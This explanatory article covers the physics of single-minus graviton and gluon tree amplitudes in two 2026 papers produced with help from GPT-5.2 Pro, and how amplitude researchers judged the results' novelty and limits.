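# How physicists and the press received the GPT-5.2 Pro graviton amplitude paper

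## Scattering amplitudes and the two papers of early 2026

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* is a preprint that OpenAI publicized on 4 March 2026. It calculates how gravitons, the hypothetical quantum particles of gravity, interact in a configuration for which textbooks give the answer zero, and finds that the answer is nonzero under special conditions. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro helped derive the result and wrote a first draft of the text. The preprint extends *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, which OpenAI announced on 13 February and which treats gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists and journalists have mostly discussed the gluon paper, and their conclusions about it do not automatically apply to the graviton paper.

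### Amplitudes, trees and helicities

Quantum theory gives only a probability for each possible outcome when two particles collide. Physicists compute that probability by squaring the magnitude of the scattering amplitude, a complex number that depends on the momenta and spins of all the incoming and outgoing particles. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva compare such predictions with their measurements. Jakub Krys, who wrote his doctoral thesis on amplitudes, points out in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that they would rather find a mismatch than an agreement, because a mismatch could mean an unknown particle or interaction. Amplitudes are also worth studying, he adds, because the expressions for two different theories sometimes resemble each other, and the resemblance can reveal an unsuspected connection.

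Physicists usually calculate an amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, line drawings that each stand for one way the particles could split, merge or exchange other particles. The sum is infinite, so they start with the simplest diagrams and add corrections in order of difficulty. The simplest diagrams branch like trees, with no closed loops, and their sum is the tree-level amplitude. Tree diagrams supply most of the answer, according to Krys, but LHC experiments need a precision of about one per cent, which requires diagrams with one, two or even three loops. Theorists still care about tree amplitudes, partly because loop calculations use them as building blocks and partly because unexpected structure is easier to see in them.

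Gluons hold quarks together inside protons and neutrons. They carry the charge they respond to, so they scatter off each other directly. Photons, which carry the electromagnetic force, have no electric charge and so barely interact with one another. Gravitons would carry gravity, as photons and gluons carry their forces. No detector has registered a graviton, but theorists can calculate how gravitons should behave by applying the rules of quantum field theory to gravity.

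Both particles are massless and have two possible helicities, plus if the particle's spin points along its direction of motion and minus if it points against it. Since LHC experimenters cannot choose the helicities of colliding gluons, theorists work out each assignment of pluses and minuses separately and then combine the results. By convention, as Physics Today's *Lovely as a tree amplitude* explains, they label every particle as outgoing and flip the helicity sign of those that are actually incoming. A gluon that enters a collision with plus helicity thus counts as a minus. In a single-minus amplitude, one particle has minus helicity under this convention and all the others have plus.

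### Why a short formula matters

Calculating how two gluons scatter into two gluons takes four diagrams, which is already "a long homework set", in the words of SLAC Today (2016), a newsletter of the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California. Two gluons scattering into six take thousands of diagrams, each with about a page of algebra. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles. For one large family of amplitudes, the final answers do not grow at all, though it would be natural to expect them to grow at the same rate, as the physics blog 4gravitons (2013) remarks in *The Parke-Taylor Amplitudes*.

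Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, then at Fermilab near Chicago, found this in 1986. They considered gluon amplitudes at tree level with exactly two minus helicities and any number of pluses. In modern notation their result is a single term:

A = ⟨rs⟩⁴ / ( ⟨12⟩ ⟨23⟩ ⟨34⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩ )

Here n is the number of gluons, r and s are the two with minus helicity, and the formula leaves out a constant and the condition that momentum is conserved. The momentum of a massless particle factors into two pairs of numbers, λ and λ̃. The angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ combines the λ of particle i with the λ of particle j (first entry times second, minus second times first), and the square bracket [ij] does the same with the λ̃. The product of the two brackets is the square of the combined momentum of i and j. An angle bracket is zero when the two λ's are proportional, so it measures how far apart the particles are in that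 half of their momentum data.

The denominator goes once around the gluons in a fixed order. For five gluons, the first two with minus helicity, the amplitude is ⟨12⟩³ divided by ⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩⟨51⟩. A sixth gluon adds one bracket to the denominator. By contrast, the naive expression for n gluons has on the order of n! terms by the gluon paper's estimate, or about forty thousand for eight gluons.

Parke and Taylor did not prove their formula. The abstract reprinted in Parke (2018) describes a squared amplitude, to lowest order in the coupling constant and to leading order in the number of colours (the kinds of charge that gluons carry). Physics Today calls the formula a conjecture, which Fritz Berends and Walter Giele proved two years later. They used a recursion, which builds the amplitude for many particles from the pieces for fewer, and both 2026 papers use it too. Guessing a formula for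 any number of particles, n, and then proving it by recursion was therefore an established method in this field long before language models could make the guess.

Researchers value such formulas partly because a single term is quick to evaluate, which helps when a loop calculation needs millions of tree amplitudes. When the diagrams do not explain why a formula is so short, that also suggests looking for the explanation elsewhere. In a letter to Physics Today, *An early route to MHV tree amplitudes*, one theorist describes noticing that the inverse brackets in the Parke–Taylor formula could be related to the expressions for freely moving fermions (the class of particles that includes electrons), which led to an early proposal about the symmetry underlying the amplitudes. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, makes the general point in a comment on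 the gluon paper that appears in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). Simple formulas, he writes, often "send us on a journey towards uncovering and understanding deep new structures". The gluon paper thanks him for discussions, so he is not a distant observer, though his view is common in the field.

The simplicity has limits. With three minus helicities, Krys notes, the expression is already much less tidy.

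### The rule about one minus

According to textbooks, the tree amplitude for more than three gluons is zero if all of them, or all but one, have plus helicity. A single-minus tree amplitude for three gluons can be nonzero if the momenta are complex or if spacetime has two time directions. The rule applies only to trees, since diagrams with loops generally give nonzero single-minus amplitudes. Physicists call the two-minus amplitudes "maximally helicity violating", or MHV, because two minuses seemed to be the most uneven mix of helicities that could occur at tree level.

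The same rule holds for gravitons. *Graviton scattering in self-dual radiative space-times* (2022) mentions it in passing as a known fact and draws a consequence for self-dual gravity, a simplified, solvable sector of Einstein's theory that theorists use as a testing ground for quantum gravity. The vanishing of the all-plus and single-minus tree amplitudes is one way to see that nothing interesting happens when particles scatter in that sector. The zero thus helped physicists understand a whole theory, and it was also useful in everyday work. Krys recalls relying on it through years of doctoral research, in both computer code and hand calculations.

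The titles of the two 2026 papers contradict this only in part. The usual argument assumes that the momenta have no special alignment, and that assumption fails in the half-collinear regime, the alignment studied in both papers. This alignment requires complex momenta or Klein signature, a spacetime with two time and two space directions that theorists use as a mathematical tool. Real momenta in our own spacetime cannot take this form, so the textbook result of zero still holds for collisions at the LHC.

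### Five authors and three dates

The gluon project began without AI. Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger suspected that the single-minus amplitudes were not always zero, and Guevara worked out expressions for them that the three could not simplify. In spring 2025 they tried ChatGPT, which "just fumbled", Strominger told Harvard's news outlet (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, Harvard Gazette, 2026). That October OpenAI hired Alexandru Lupsasca, a former doctoral student of Strominger's, as the first recruit to a new science programme. Lupsasca invited Strominger to bring a hard problem to the company, and he visited in January 2026.

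OpenAI announced the gluon paper on 13 February and said then that GPT-5.2 had already helped extend the amplitudes from gluons to gravitons. The graviton paper followed on 4 March, with OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), which links to a transcript of the researchers' first exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro about gravitons.

The date of that exchange is uncertain. Every page of the transcript that OpenAI (2026) released is stamped 28 February 2026, 2:01 AM, which most likely records when someone printed the chat. According to *Doing Vibe Physics*, Latent Space's write-up of a podcast interview with Lupsasca, the researchers spent about three weeks checking the graviton results after the model produced them. Counting back from 4 March puts the first graviton work in about the second week of February, which fits the remark in the gluon announcement. The interval between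 the first prompt and the finished paper was therefore almost certainly longer than the four days the stamp might suggest.

Both papers have the same five authors. At the time their affiliations were:

- Alfredo Guevara, Institute for Advanced Study
- Alexandru Lupsasca, Vanderbilt University and OpenAI (on leave from Vanderbilt)
- David Skinner, University of Cambridge
- Andrew Strominger, Harvard University
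- Kevin Weil, OpenAI, who signed "on behalf of OpenAI"

Two of the five, Lupsasca and Weil, worked for OpenAI, whose model the group used. Lupsasca is also the named author of both OpenAI announcements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Weil, the vice president in charge of the science programme, announced his departure on 17 April 2026. Strominger held no post at OpenAI, but he thanks it for its hospitality in both papers. The group was close-knit before OpenAI became involved. Guevara, too, had worked with Strominger at Harvard, from 2020 to 2024.

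### What the gluon paper established

By hand, the physicists had calculated the single-minus amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons in the half-collinear regime. Once they removed some standard factors, what remained consisted entirely of signs, each +1 or −1 according to whether some square bracket is positive or negative. Three gluons need one term, four need two, five need eight and six need 32, and every one of those 32 is a product of four signs. GPT-5.2 Pro rewrote these expressions for a smaller region, in which one ingoing gluon decays into all the others, and there they collapse into short products. The amplitude for four gluons becomes

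¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

where sg₁₂ is the sign of [12]. If the two signs inside either pair of parentheses disagree, the amplitude is zero. If they agree in both, it is +1 or −1. From the four worked cases the model then conjectured a formula for any number n of gluons: a product of n − 2 factors of this type, so four factors for six gluons. An unreleased OpenAI model, which the gluon paper credits alongside GPT-5.2 Pro, spent roughly 12 hours on the problem, OpenAI reports, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the answer with the Berends–Giele recursion and against the soft theorem, which dictates how an amplitude must behave as the energy of one particle goes to zero.

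The 32-term expression is valid throughout the half-collinear regime, but the four-factor one is valid only in the decay region, so some of the striking reduction in length comes from covering a narrower case. Guevara and colleagues acknowledge this and promise a longer general formula for the rest of the regime in later work. They also think it entirely possible that a better choice of variables would give a still simpler formula, even outside the decay region.

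Most outside commentary is about this first paper, partly because several early reactions came out before the graviton paper existed. In one of these, a February roundup, Anthropic (2026), a direct competitor of OpenAI, judged the nonzero gluon amplitude to be the main result and considered the paper interesting with or without the short formula. Krys wrote about a month after the gluon announcement and had the graviton transcript, but he still devoted the body of his essay to gluons and discussed gravitons mainly in an addendum.

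## What the graviton paper proves

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) proves two formulas. One gives the single-minus tree amplitude for any number of gravitons anywhere in the half-collinear regime, as a long sum over tree-shaped graphs. The other is a short product that holds only in one part of that regime, the decay region. The paper also derives the short formula from a symmetry of gravity, but that derivation needs assumptions that the calculation with trees does not.

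The formulas are easiest to read in the coordinates that the authors choose. They write the two halves of graviton i's momentum as λ = (1, zᵢ) and λ̃ = ωᵢ(1, z̃ᵢ), where ωᵢ acts as an energy and the numbers zᵢ and z̃ᵢ together fix a direction. The brackets are then

⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ  and  [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)

Swapping i and j changes the sign of either bracket. In the half-collinear regime all the z's are equal, so every angle bracket is zero. The square brackets can be nonzero because the z̃'s can still differ.

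### The argument for zero and its loophole

The usual proof that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish is a counting argument, which Guevara and colleagues spell out in the gluon paper. Each gluon contributes a polarization vector, which encodes its helicity. The formula for that vector contains an arbitrary "reference spinor", a pair of numbers like λ. The choice of reference spinor cannot affect the amplitude, so theorists can pick whichever makes the calculation easiest. For a single-minus amplitude, the best choice is the λ of the minus gluon, because it makes all the polarization vectors orthogonal to one another.

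An amplitude is a number, so each of the n polarization vectors must be paired with another vector in a dot product. The dot product of two polarization vectors is zero, so each must be paired with a momentum instead. Momenta come from the vertices, the points where lines in a Feynman diagram meet, and a tree diagram for n gluons supplies at most n − 2 of them. That is two too few, so every term is zero. The same argument applies to gravity. A graviton's polarization is a product of two such vectors and a vertex supplies two momenta, so there are 2n vectors to pair and at most 2n − 4 momenta.

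The proof that the amplitude is zero depends on a convenient choice of reference spinor. The polarization vector of a plus-helicity particle a has the angle bracket between the reference spinor and particle a in its denominator. The proof uses the minus particle's spinor as the reference, so this becomes the bracket between a and the minus particle. That bracket is zero in the half-collinear regime, so the proof fails there because it would require dividing by zero. Showing that the amplitude is nonzero still requires a calculation.

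Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, explains the same loophole in a way that makes the outcome easier to see. Noah Miller, a physicist in Princeton, has written papers with Guevara, and this review grew out of notes for another joint project. The calculation starts with an intermediate quantity called a current, in which the minus graviton does not yet satisfy p² = 0, the condition for a massless particle. The amplitude is the limit of p² times the current as p² goes to zero, so it can be nonzero only if the current grows like 1/p². Individual diagrams contain such terms, but they cancel in the sum, leaving only angle brackets in the denominators. For generic momenta, the current is therefore finite and the amplitude vanishes. If all the angle brackets are zero, however, the current is infinite, and its product with p² can have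 a finite, nonzero limit.

The three-graviton case shows how this happens. Here p² equals ⟨12⟩[12] and the current is proportional to [12]/⟨12⟩, so the angle brackets cancel in the product, leaving [12]². Lecture courses such as *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017) teach this three-particle exception. The two 2026 papers add that it is the first member of a family with any number of particles. Guevara, Himwich and Miller still expressed the older view in 2025, remarking in a footnote to *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an Lw(1+∞) Ward Identity* that self-dual amplitudes vanish at tree level.

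### Why the result predicts no collision

For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, as *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (2013) explains, [ij] is the complex conjugate of ⟨ij⟩, so one cannot vanish without the other. If every angle bracket vanished, every square bracket would too, and all the particles would be moving in exactly the same direction. The new formulas consist of square brackets, so they would also vanish. In Klein signature, λ and λ̃ are independent pairs of real numbers, so the angle brackets can all vanish while the square brackets do not. Experiments take place in ordinary spacetime, so the graviton paper makes no prediction that they could test.

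Even in Klein signature, the single-minus amplitude is nonzero only for certain momenta. The full amplitude is a product of two parts. One is an ordinary function of the momenta, the "stripped amplitude" M, which is what all the formulas below give. The other is a product of delta functions, each zero everywhere except for an infinitely sharp spike at a single point. Amplitudes usually have four delta functions, one to conserve each component of momentum. The single-minus amplitude for n gravitons has n + 1, of which two enforce momentum conservation and n − 1 force the angle brackets to zero. For three gravitons that makes the usual four. Each additional graviton adds one more condition, which further restricts the momenta for which the amplitude is nonzero.

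The spikes come from the iε term in the factor 1/(p² + iε), which a particle contributes when it travels between two vertices. Here ε is an infinitesimal positive number, and theorists normally drop the term. For real momenta, the factor equals the ordinary 1/p² plus a spike at p² = 0, which doesn't contribute at generic momenta. In *N = 4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) point out that all tree amplitudes in Klein signature have such spikes, including the Parke–Taylor ones. The single-minus amplitudes are unusual because their ordinary part is zero, leaving only the spikes. The four physicists work at Queen Mary University of London and are outside the original group, but they did most of their calculations with Anthropic's model Claude, and checked all of them.

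The analysis by Brandhuber and colleagues also narrows one claim in the two 2026 papers. Both abstracts describe the amplitudes as nonvanishing in Klein space "or for complexified momenta". Brandhuber and colleagues say that physicists treat a tree amplitude with complex momenta as an ordinary function without spikes, which makes the single-minus amplitude exactly zero. In a footnote to the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues are more cautious about the complex case, describing it as something they believe and would like to understand. The result is firm only in Klein space. Brandhuber and colleagues add that the amplitudes are confined to such a thin slice of possible momenta that they do not contribute to cross sections, which determine how often a given collision happens.

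### From a recursion to a sum over trees

To find out what the amplitude is, Guevara and colleagues start from the Berends–Giele recursion for gravity. It assigns a value to every group of plus-helicity gravitons, beginning with the value 1 for each graviton on its own. For a larger group S, the recipe is:

1. Split S into two smaller groups, A and B.
2. Multiply the values of A and B by each other and by [A,B]², where [A,B] is the sum of all brackets [ij] with i in A and j in B.
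3. Add up the results for every possible split.
4. Divide by the squared total momentum of S, including the iε.

When S contains all n − 1 plus gravitons, multiplying the recursion's result by the squared momentum of the last graviton and letting that square go to zero gives the amplitude. This procedure is equivalent to adding up all tree-level Feynman diagrams. The graviton recursion includes every split because gravitons carry no colour and have no order, whereas the gluon recursion uses only splits that respect the gluons' fixed order.

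Theorists already knew the solution outside the half-collinear regime. It is a sum over a different kind of tree, called a Cayley tree, in which each point stands for a graviton and the lines connect all the points without forming a loop. Cayley trees do not correspond one to one with Feynman diagrams, but the two sums are equal. Miller traces this way of writing gravity amplitudes back to work from the late 1990s. The new step is to keep the iε throughout and work out what the sum becomes when all the angle brackets vanish.

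The answer is again a sum over Cayley trees, but now each line between gravitons u and v contributes the size of their square bracket, |[uv]|, multiplied by either 1 or 0. Removing the line splits the tree into a group A containing u and a group B containing v, and the factor depends on whether [A,B] and [uv] have the same sign. In the "advanced" version of the sum, a tree counts only if the signs agree at every line, and in the "retarded" version, only if they disagree at every line. The general amplitude combines both versions over all the ways of dividing the gravitons into groups.

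With four gravitons there are three plus-helicity points and three trees to connect them, hence six terms in the two versions together. These simplify to

M₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( |[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]| )

which treats all four gravitons alike. With five gravitons there are 16 trees on four points, and the general expression has two sums over these plus four sums over the three-point trees: 32 + 12 = 44 terms. Guevara and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is if anything an understatement. The number of trees on m points is m to the power m − 2, so for ten gravitons the largest sums have 9⁷, or almost five million, trees each.

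The general formula is explicit and complete, but it quickly becomes unmanageable. Brandhuber and colleagues give the same expression for four gravitons and observe that its symmetry and scaling properties fix it up to an overall constant. This supports the four-graviton result, although they rely on the graviton paper for the premise that the amplitude is nonzero. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) provides a more independent check of the gluon paper. It starts from correlations between gluon fields in a curved spacetime and recovers the four-gluon amplitude, including its restriction to the half-collinear regime.

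### The decay region and the product formula

The short formula also requires that, in at least one frame of reference, the minus-helicity graviton, number n, has negative ω and all the others have positive ω. This can be read as one ingoing graviton decaying into n − 1 outgoing ones, although a spacetime with two time directions has no absolute distinction between ingoing and outgoing. Momentum conservation then makes z̃ₙ the average of the outgoing z̃'s, weighted by their ω's.

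The gluon formula needs only this condition on the ω's. For gravitons there is also a condition on the z̃'s: exactly one outgoing graviton, the "outlier", lies above the average, and all the rest lie below it. If the outlier is number n − 1 and the rest are numbered from the bottom up, the condition reads

z̃₁ < z̃₂ < ⋯ < z̃ₙ₋₂ < z̃ₙ < z̃ₙ₋₁

Three outgoing gravitons always include an outlier above or below the average, so for four gravitons in total, the condition is just a choice of labels. With five or more, it actually excludes some cases.

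Inside this region the amplitude is a product of n − 2 factors:

M₁…ₙ = ∏ᵢ ( [i+1, i] + [i+2, i] + ⋯ + [n−1, i] ), with i running from 1 to n − 2

Every outgoing graviton except the outlier has one factor, which adds up its brackets with the outgoing gravitons above it. For five gravitons the 44 terms shrink to

M₁₂₃₄₅ = ( [21] + [31] + [41] ) ( [32] + [42] ) [43]

Guevara and colleagues call each factor a soft factor, after the low-energy factors in soft theorems. All the brackets in the formula are positive in this region. The graviton amplitude varies continuously with the momenta, unlike the gluon amplitude, which jumps between whole numbers.

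### Four gravitons worked out

Small whole numbers are enough to test the formula:

| Graviton | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| z̃ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The ω's add up to zero, and so do the products ωz̃ (0 + 1 + 5 − 6), so momentum balances. Graviton 4 comes in at the average, 2, with graviton 3 above it and gravitons 1 and 2 below. The outgoing brackets are [21] = 1, [31] = 5 and [32] = 4. The product formula gives

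([21] + [31]) [32] = (1 + 5) · 4 = 24

The general formula also uses the brackets that pair graviton 4 with gravitons 1, 2 and 3, which have sizes 6, 3 and 9 respectively. It gives ½(1·9 + 5·3 + 6·4) = ½(9 + 15 + 24) = 24, the same answer.

The proof that the two always agree in the decay region goes through the trees. When all the outgoing ω's are positive, every tree has at least one line at which the signs agree, so the retarded sum is zero. Most of the general formula disappears with it, and a single advanced sum over the outgoing gravitons remains. In the example this sum has three candidates:

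| Lines in the tree | Product of brackets | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 1 · 4 = 4 | yes |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 5 · 4 = 20 | yes |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 1 · 5 = 5 | no |

The last tree is excluded because of the line 1–2. Removing that line separates graviton 2 from gravitons 1 and 3, and the bracket between the two groups is [12] + [32] = −1 + 4 = 3, which is positive, while [12] is −1. The two trees that count are "increasing", meaning that the labels only go up along the path from any point to the outlier, graviton 3. In the excluded tree, the path from graviton 2 goes down to 1 before reaching 3. For any number of gravitons, the outlier condition guarantees that all the increasing trees count and no others do. Here they add up to 4 + 20 = 24.

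There are still many increasing trees when n is large, 40,320 for ten gravitons. The directed matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory, replaces the whole sum by one determinant. Draw an arrow from each outgoing graviton to every outgoing graviton with a higher label, and give the arrow the size of their bracket as its weight. Then make a matrix with one row and one column for each graviton except the outlier. The diagonal entry for graviton i is the total weight of the arrows leaving it, and the entry in row i and column j is minus the weight of the arrow from i to j. In the example the matrix is

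```
6   −1
0    4
```

The 6 is the combined weight of the arrows from graviton 1 to gravitons 2 and 3, and the 4 is the weight of the arrow from 2 to 3. The lower-left entry is zero because no arrow leads from 2 back to 1. The determinant is 6 · 4 − (−1) · 0 = 24. Since arrows only lead upwards, the matrix has only zeros below the diagonal for any number of gravitons. Its determinant is therefore the product of its diagonal entries, which are the factors of the product formula.

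OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with bringing in this theorem. Its undirected version was already a familiar tool for gravity amplitudes. Guevara, Himwich and Miller used it in 2025 to study another determinant, the mathematician Andrew Hodges's formula for graviton amplitudes with two minus helicities. Guevara and colleagues identify the directed version as the new ingredient compared with their gluon proof.

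### The derivation from symmetry

Roger Penrose solved the classical equations of self-dual gravity half a century ago. The solutions are rich and highly nonlinear, and an infinite-dimensional symmetry group known as Lw(1+∞) generates them. Tree amplitudes are supposed to contain the same information in another form, so it was puzzling that self-dual gravity appeared to have almost no tree amplitudes. Guevara and colleagues present this puzzle as a motivation for their paper. If the single-minus amplitudes are nonzero for any number of gravitons, they could contain this information. Guevara and colleagues then ask whether the symmetry that generates the solutions also generates the amplitudes.

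A symmetry constrains amplitudes through equations called Ward identities. The relevant one relates the amplitude for n gravitons to the amplitude for n − 1, with a plus-helicity graviton s removed. The larger amplitude is half the sum of one term for each remaining graviton i. Each term is |[si]| times the smaller amplitude, evaluated with the λ̃ of s added to that of i.

In the example, s is graviton 1. The amplitude for the other three is |[23]|, the only form that the basic symmetries of spacetime allow, up to a constant. Adding graviton 1's λ̃ to graviton 2's changes |[23]| from 4 to 9. Adding it to graviton 3's instead gives 3, and adding it to graviton 4's leaves the value at 4. The weights are 1, 5 and 6, so the identity gives ½(1·9 + 5·3 + 6·4) = 24. The three terms in this sum are the same as those in the general four-graviton formula.

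Repeating the step builds up the amplitude for any number of gravitons from the one for three, and the authors show by induction that the product formula results. The derivation depends on two assumptions:

- The Ward identity holds for single-minus amplitudes. Guevara, Himwich and Miller had proved it for amplitudes with two minus helicities, and the graviton paper carries it over.
- The amplitude is analytic, meaning that one smooth formula describes it throughout the ordered region. The induction itself works only when the added graviton has a very small ω, so that adding its λ̃ to another graviton's cannot reverse the sign of a relevant bracket. Analyticity then extends the answer to larger values.

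The recursion requires neither assumption. It starts from the Feynman rules, arrives at the same product, and shows that the amplitude has no jumps or singularities inside the ordered region. The product formula would therefore hold even if the symmetry argument were wrong. The two derivations also support each other. The authors verify by algebra that the product satisfies the Ward identity, and the recursion proves that the product is the amplitude. So within the ordered region, and for a sufficiently soft added graviton, the identity follows from the Feynman rules and no longer has to be assumed.

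That is a narrower result than the one in the announcement, where OpenAI writes without qualification that the single-minus amplitudes "realize" the symmetry. The paper establishes this in the decay region, and Guevara and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether the symmetry can determine the amplitude anywhere else. They also set aside the extra terms that the symmetry produces exactly at the walls, where brackets change sign.

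### Outside the decay region

A five-graviton example shows how the product formula fails. Suppose the four outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1, 5 and 10, and the ingoing one has ω = −4 and z̃ = 4. Two outgoing gravitons have z̃ below the average of 4 and two have z̃ above it, so there is no outlier. Eight of the 16 trees count, and they add up to 1,436. The product formula would give (1 + 5 + 10)(4 + 9)(5) = 1,040.

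The matrix-tree theorem doesn't apply without an outlier, because it needs a fixed weight for every line, and whether a line counts then depends on how the rest of the tree is arranged. Guevara and colleagues conclude that this rules out a simple determinant like the one Hodges found, and they give it as their reason for introducing the outlier condition. So they chose the decay region because the answer simplifies there.

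For the rest of the half-collinear regime, the proven answer is the long sum over trees, and the authors leave open whether it has a shorter form. Brandhuber and colleagues also list closed formulas for five or more gravitons as future work. They see one hint of further structure in the graviton amplitudes, which contain the absolute values of certain brackets where the gluon amplitudes contain their signs. Physicists can build many other gravity amplitudes by combining two gluon-type amplitudes, a relation called the double copy. The resemblance suggests that something similar happens here, but Brandhuber and colleagues could not identify the two amplitudes to combine.

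## How new and how useful amplitude researchers found the result

The most direct public exchange about novelty took place in the comments under 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, which is about the gluon paper. The post's author, Matt von Hippel, is a former amplitude researcher who now writes about physics. He helped mentor Guevara, then a master's student. The commenter, Vasily Sotnikov, is a particle theorist. Neither declares a tie to an AI company.

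Sotnikov accepts that the result is new and thinks the closed formula should interest people in the field. He objects to what he reads as the paper's main message, starting with its title, that everyone thought these amplitudes were zero and the authors found that they are not. The angle and square brackets are independent when momenta are complex. He argues that people who work with helicities should hardly be surprised that the amplitudes need not vanish in that case, because three-particle amplitudes exist for essentially the same reason. He quotes a LinkedIn post in which one of the authors called the zero a decades-old assumption that had turned out to be wrong, and he hopes that attentive referees will catch the problem.

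Von Hippel grants that a specialist could have guessed the loophole, but he suspects few had thought it through. He thinks a paper is justified if it tells most colleagues something they don't expect, even if an expert who knew where to look could have worked it out. He had faced a similar argument over a paper he coauthored on cube-root singularities in amplitudes. Some referees said such singularities were to be expected, but he and his coauthors kept meeting people at conferences who were sure they were impossible.

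The known evidence about specialists' beliefs supports von Hippel's view, because Krys relied on the zero for years and Guevara himself was still repeating it in 2025.

### How close the three-particle case is

Von Hippel also asked Sotnikov how direct the link to three particles is, since the new amplitudes require something much more specific than complex momenta. The papers largely answer this. For three massless particles, as Miller explains, momentum conservation allows only two possibilities: either all the λ's are proportional to one another or all the λ̃'s are. The first is the half-collinear alignment, so three particles can be half-collinear without any extra condition. Four or more particles can conserve momentum in many other ways, but Guevara and colleagues state in the gluon paper that, by an induction argument, the amplitude can be nonzero only when every angle bracket vanishes,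 which requires the alignment. Miller accordingly treats the three-particle amplitude as a special case of the new family, which supports Sotnikov's analogy.

The analogy is less useful as a guide to the calculation. A physicist who followed Sotnikov's hint and evaluated the standard expressions with complex momenta would still have found the textbook answer of zero for four or more particles. As Brandhuber and colleagues explain, the nonzero answer appears only in Klein signature and with the iε term kept. The three-particle case therefore shows that the proof of vanishing has a gap, but not that the amplitude is nonzero for more particles.

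The older literature contained a hint about where to look. In a footnote to the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues credit Edward Witten with observing that single-minus tree amplitudes are confined to a point in twistor space, which physicists use as an alternative to ordinary spacetime. In the classification from Witten's 2004 paper, a tree amplitude with q minus helicities is nonzero only if the particles lie on a curve of degree q − 1. With two minuses, the Parke–Taylor case, the curve is a straight line (degree one), and with one minus it shrinks to a point (degree zero). Brandhuber and colleagues note that the particles lie at a single point exactly when all angle brackets vanish.

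Specialists could therefore have known since 2004 where any nonzero single-minus amplitude would have to occur. The gluon and graviton papers showed that the amplitude is nonzero there and gave its value. The wording in both abstracts, "often presumed to vanish", is fair, but the claim that the whole field had been wrong for decades is overstated.

### The puzzle about self-dual theories

Guevara and colleagues also present the graviton paper as an answer to a mismatch in self-dual gravity, which has Penrose's rich solutions but almost no tree amplitudes. In Miller's description, a self-dual spacetime contains interacting gravitational waves of positive helicity and none of negative helicity. Tree diagrams build a classical solution by starting with simple waves and adding their interactions one vertex at a time, so rich solutions should come with rich tree amplitudes.

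Self-dual gravity has only one kind of vertex, with two plus ends and one minus end, and every internal line joins a plus end to a minus end. A tree with v vertices has v − 1 internal lines. Its vertices have 2v plus ends and v minus ends in total, and the internal lines use v − 1 of each, leaving v + 1 plus ends and exactly one minus end for the external particles. Every tree amplitude in the theory is therefore a single-minus amplitude. If these all vanish for more than three gravitons, the theory has almost no nonzero tree amplitudes to account for its solutions. The same count and the same puzzle apply to the self-dual version of the theory of gluons.

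The two papers differ in how firmly they offer a solution. The gluon paper says the new amplitudes "potentially" resolve the tension, while the graviton paper adds that the symmetry behind Penrose's solutions also generates the amplitudes of the decay region. This parallel is suggestive, but it covers only that region, and neither abstract claims to reconstruct a classical solution from amplitudes. The half-collinear amplitudes give physicists something to work with, but that is less than showing that these amplitudes contain everything in Penrose's solutions.

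The puzzle also looks less dramatic given that the currents from which physicists extract the amplitudes are nonzero for ordinary momenta. The tree diagrams therefore contain the classical information, which disappears only in the last step, when physicists extract the amplitude from the current. Miller devotes an appendix to how these currents, the classical solutions and the amplitudes are related.

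The discovery also made little difference to the review by Miller, a specialist close to the group. The review keeps the rule that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish, mentions the half-collinear exception in a footnote and a short paragraph, and still describes the one-loop amplitudes with all plus helicities as the only non-trivial ones in self-dual gravity. Miller uses the rule to argue that those loop amplitudes contain no logarithms or similar functions and must be a ratio of brackets. Cutting the loop in two leaves either a pair of single-minus trees or a pair that includes an all-plus tree, and both products vanish. Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the newly found tree amplitudes affect the loop amplitudes after all, a question nobody has yet answered.

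### Work from outside the original group

Brandhuber and colleagues quickly built on both papers. They worked mainly in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a relative of the theory of gluons that theorists use to test ideas because it has so much symmetry. It contains gluons and partner particles, and a "superamplitude" combines the amplitudes for all of them into one expression. The group constructed the superamplitude that contains the single-minus gluon amplitude, then did the same for gravitons in N = 8 supergravity, the corresponding theory of gravity.

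Brandhuber and colleagues were looking for a hidden symmetry of the theory, called dual superconformal symmetry, which Feynman diagrams do not reveal. Physicists had proved that tree amplitudes respect it, but the proof relies on BCFW recursion, a standard method named after Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten. BCFW recursion shifts the momenta by a complex variable and rebuilds the amplitude from the isolated values of that variable at which some internal particle's p² is zero. In the half-collinear regime all angle brackets vanish, so p² is zero for every value of the variable and the method has no isolated values to use. The old proof therefore did not cover the single-minus amplitudes. Brandhuber and colleagues rewrote the signs in the gluon amplitude in suitable variables and proved that it also respects the symmetry, for any number of particles.

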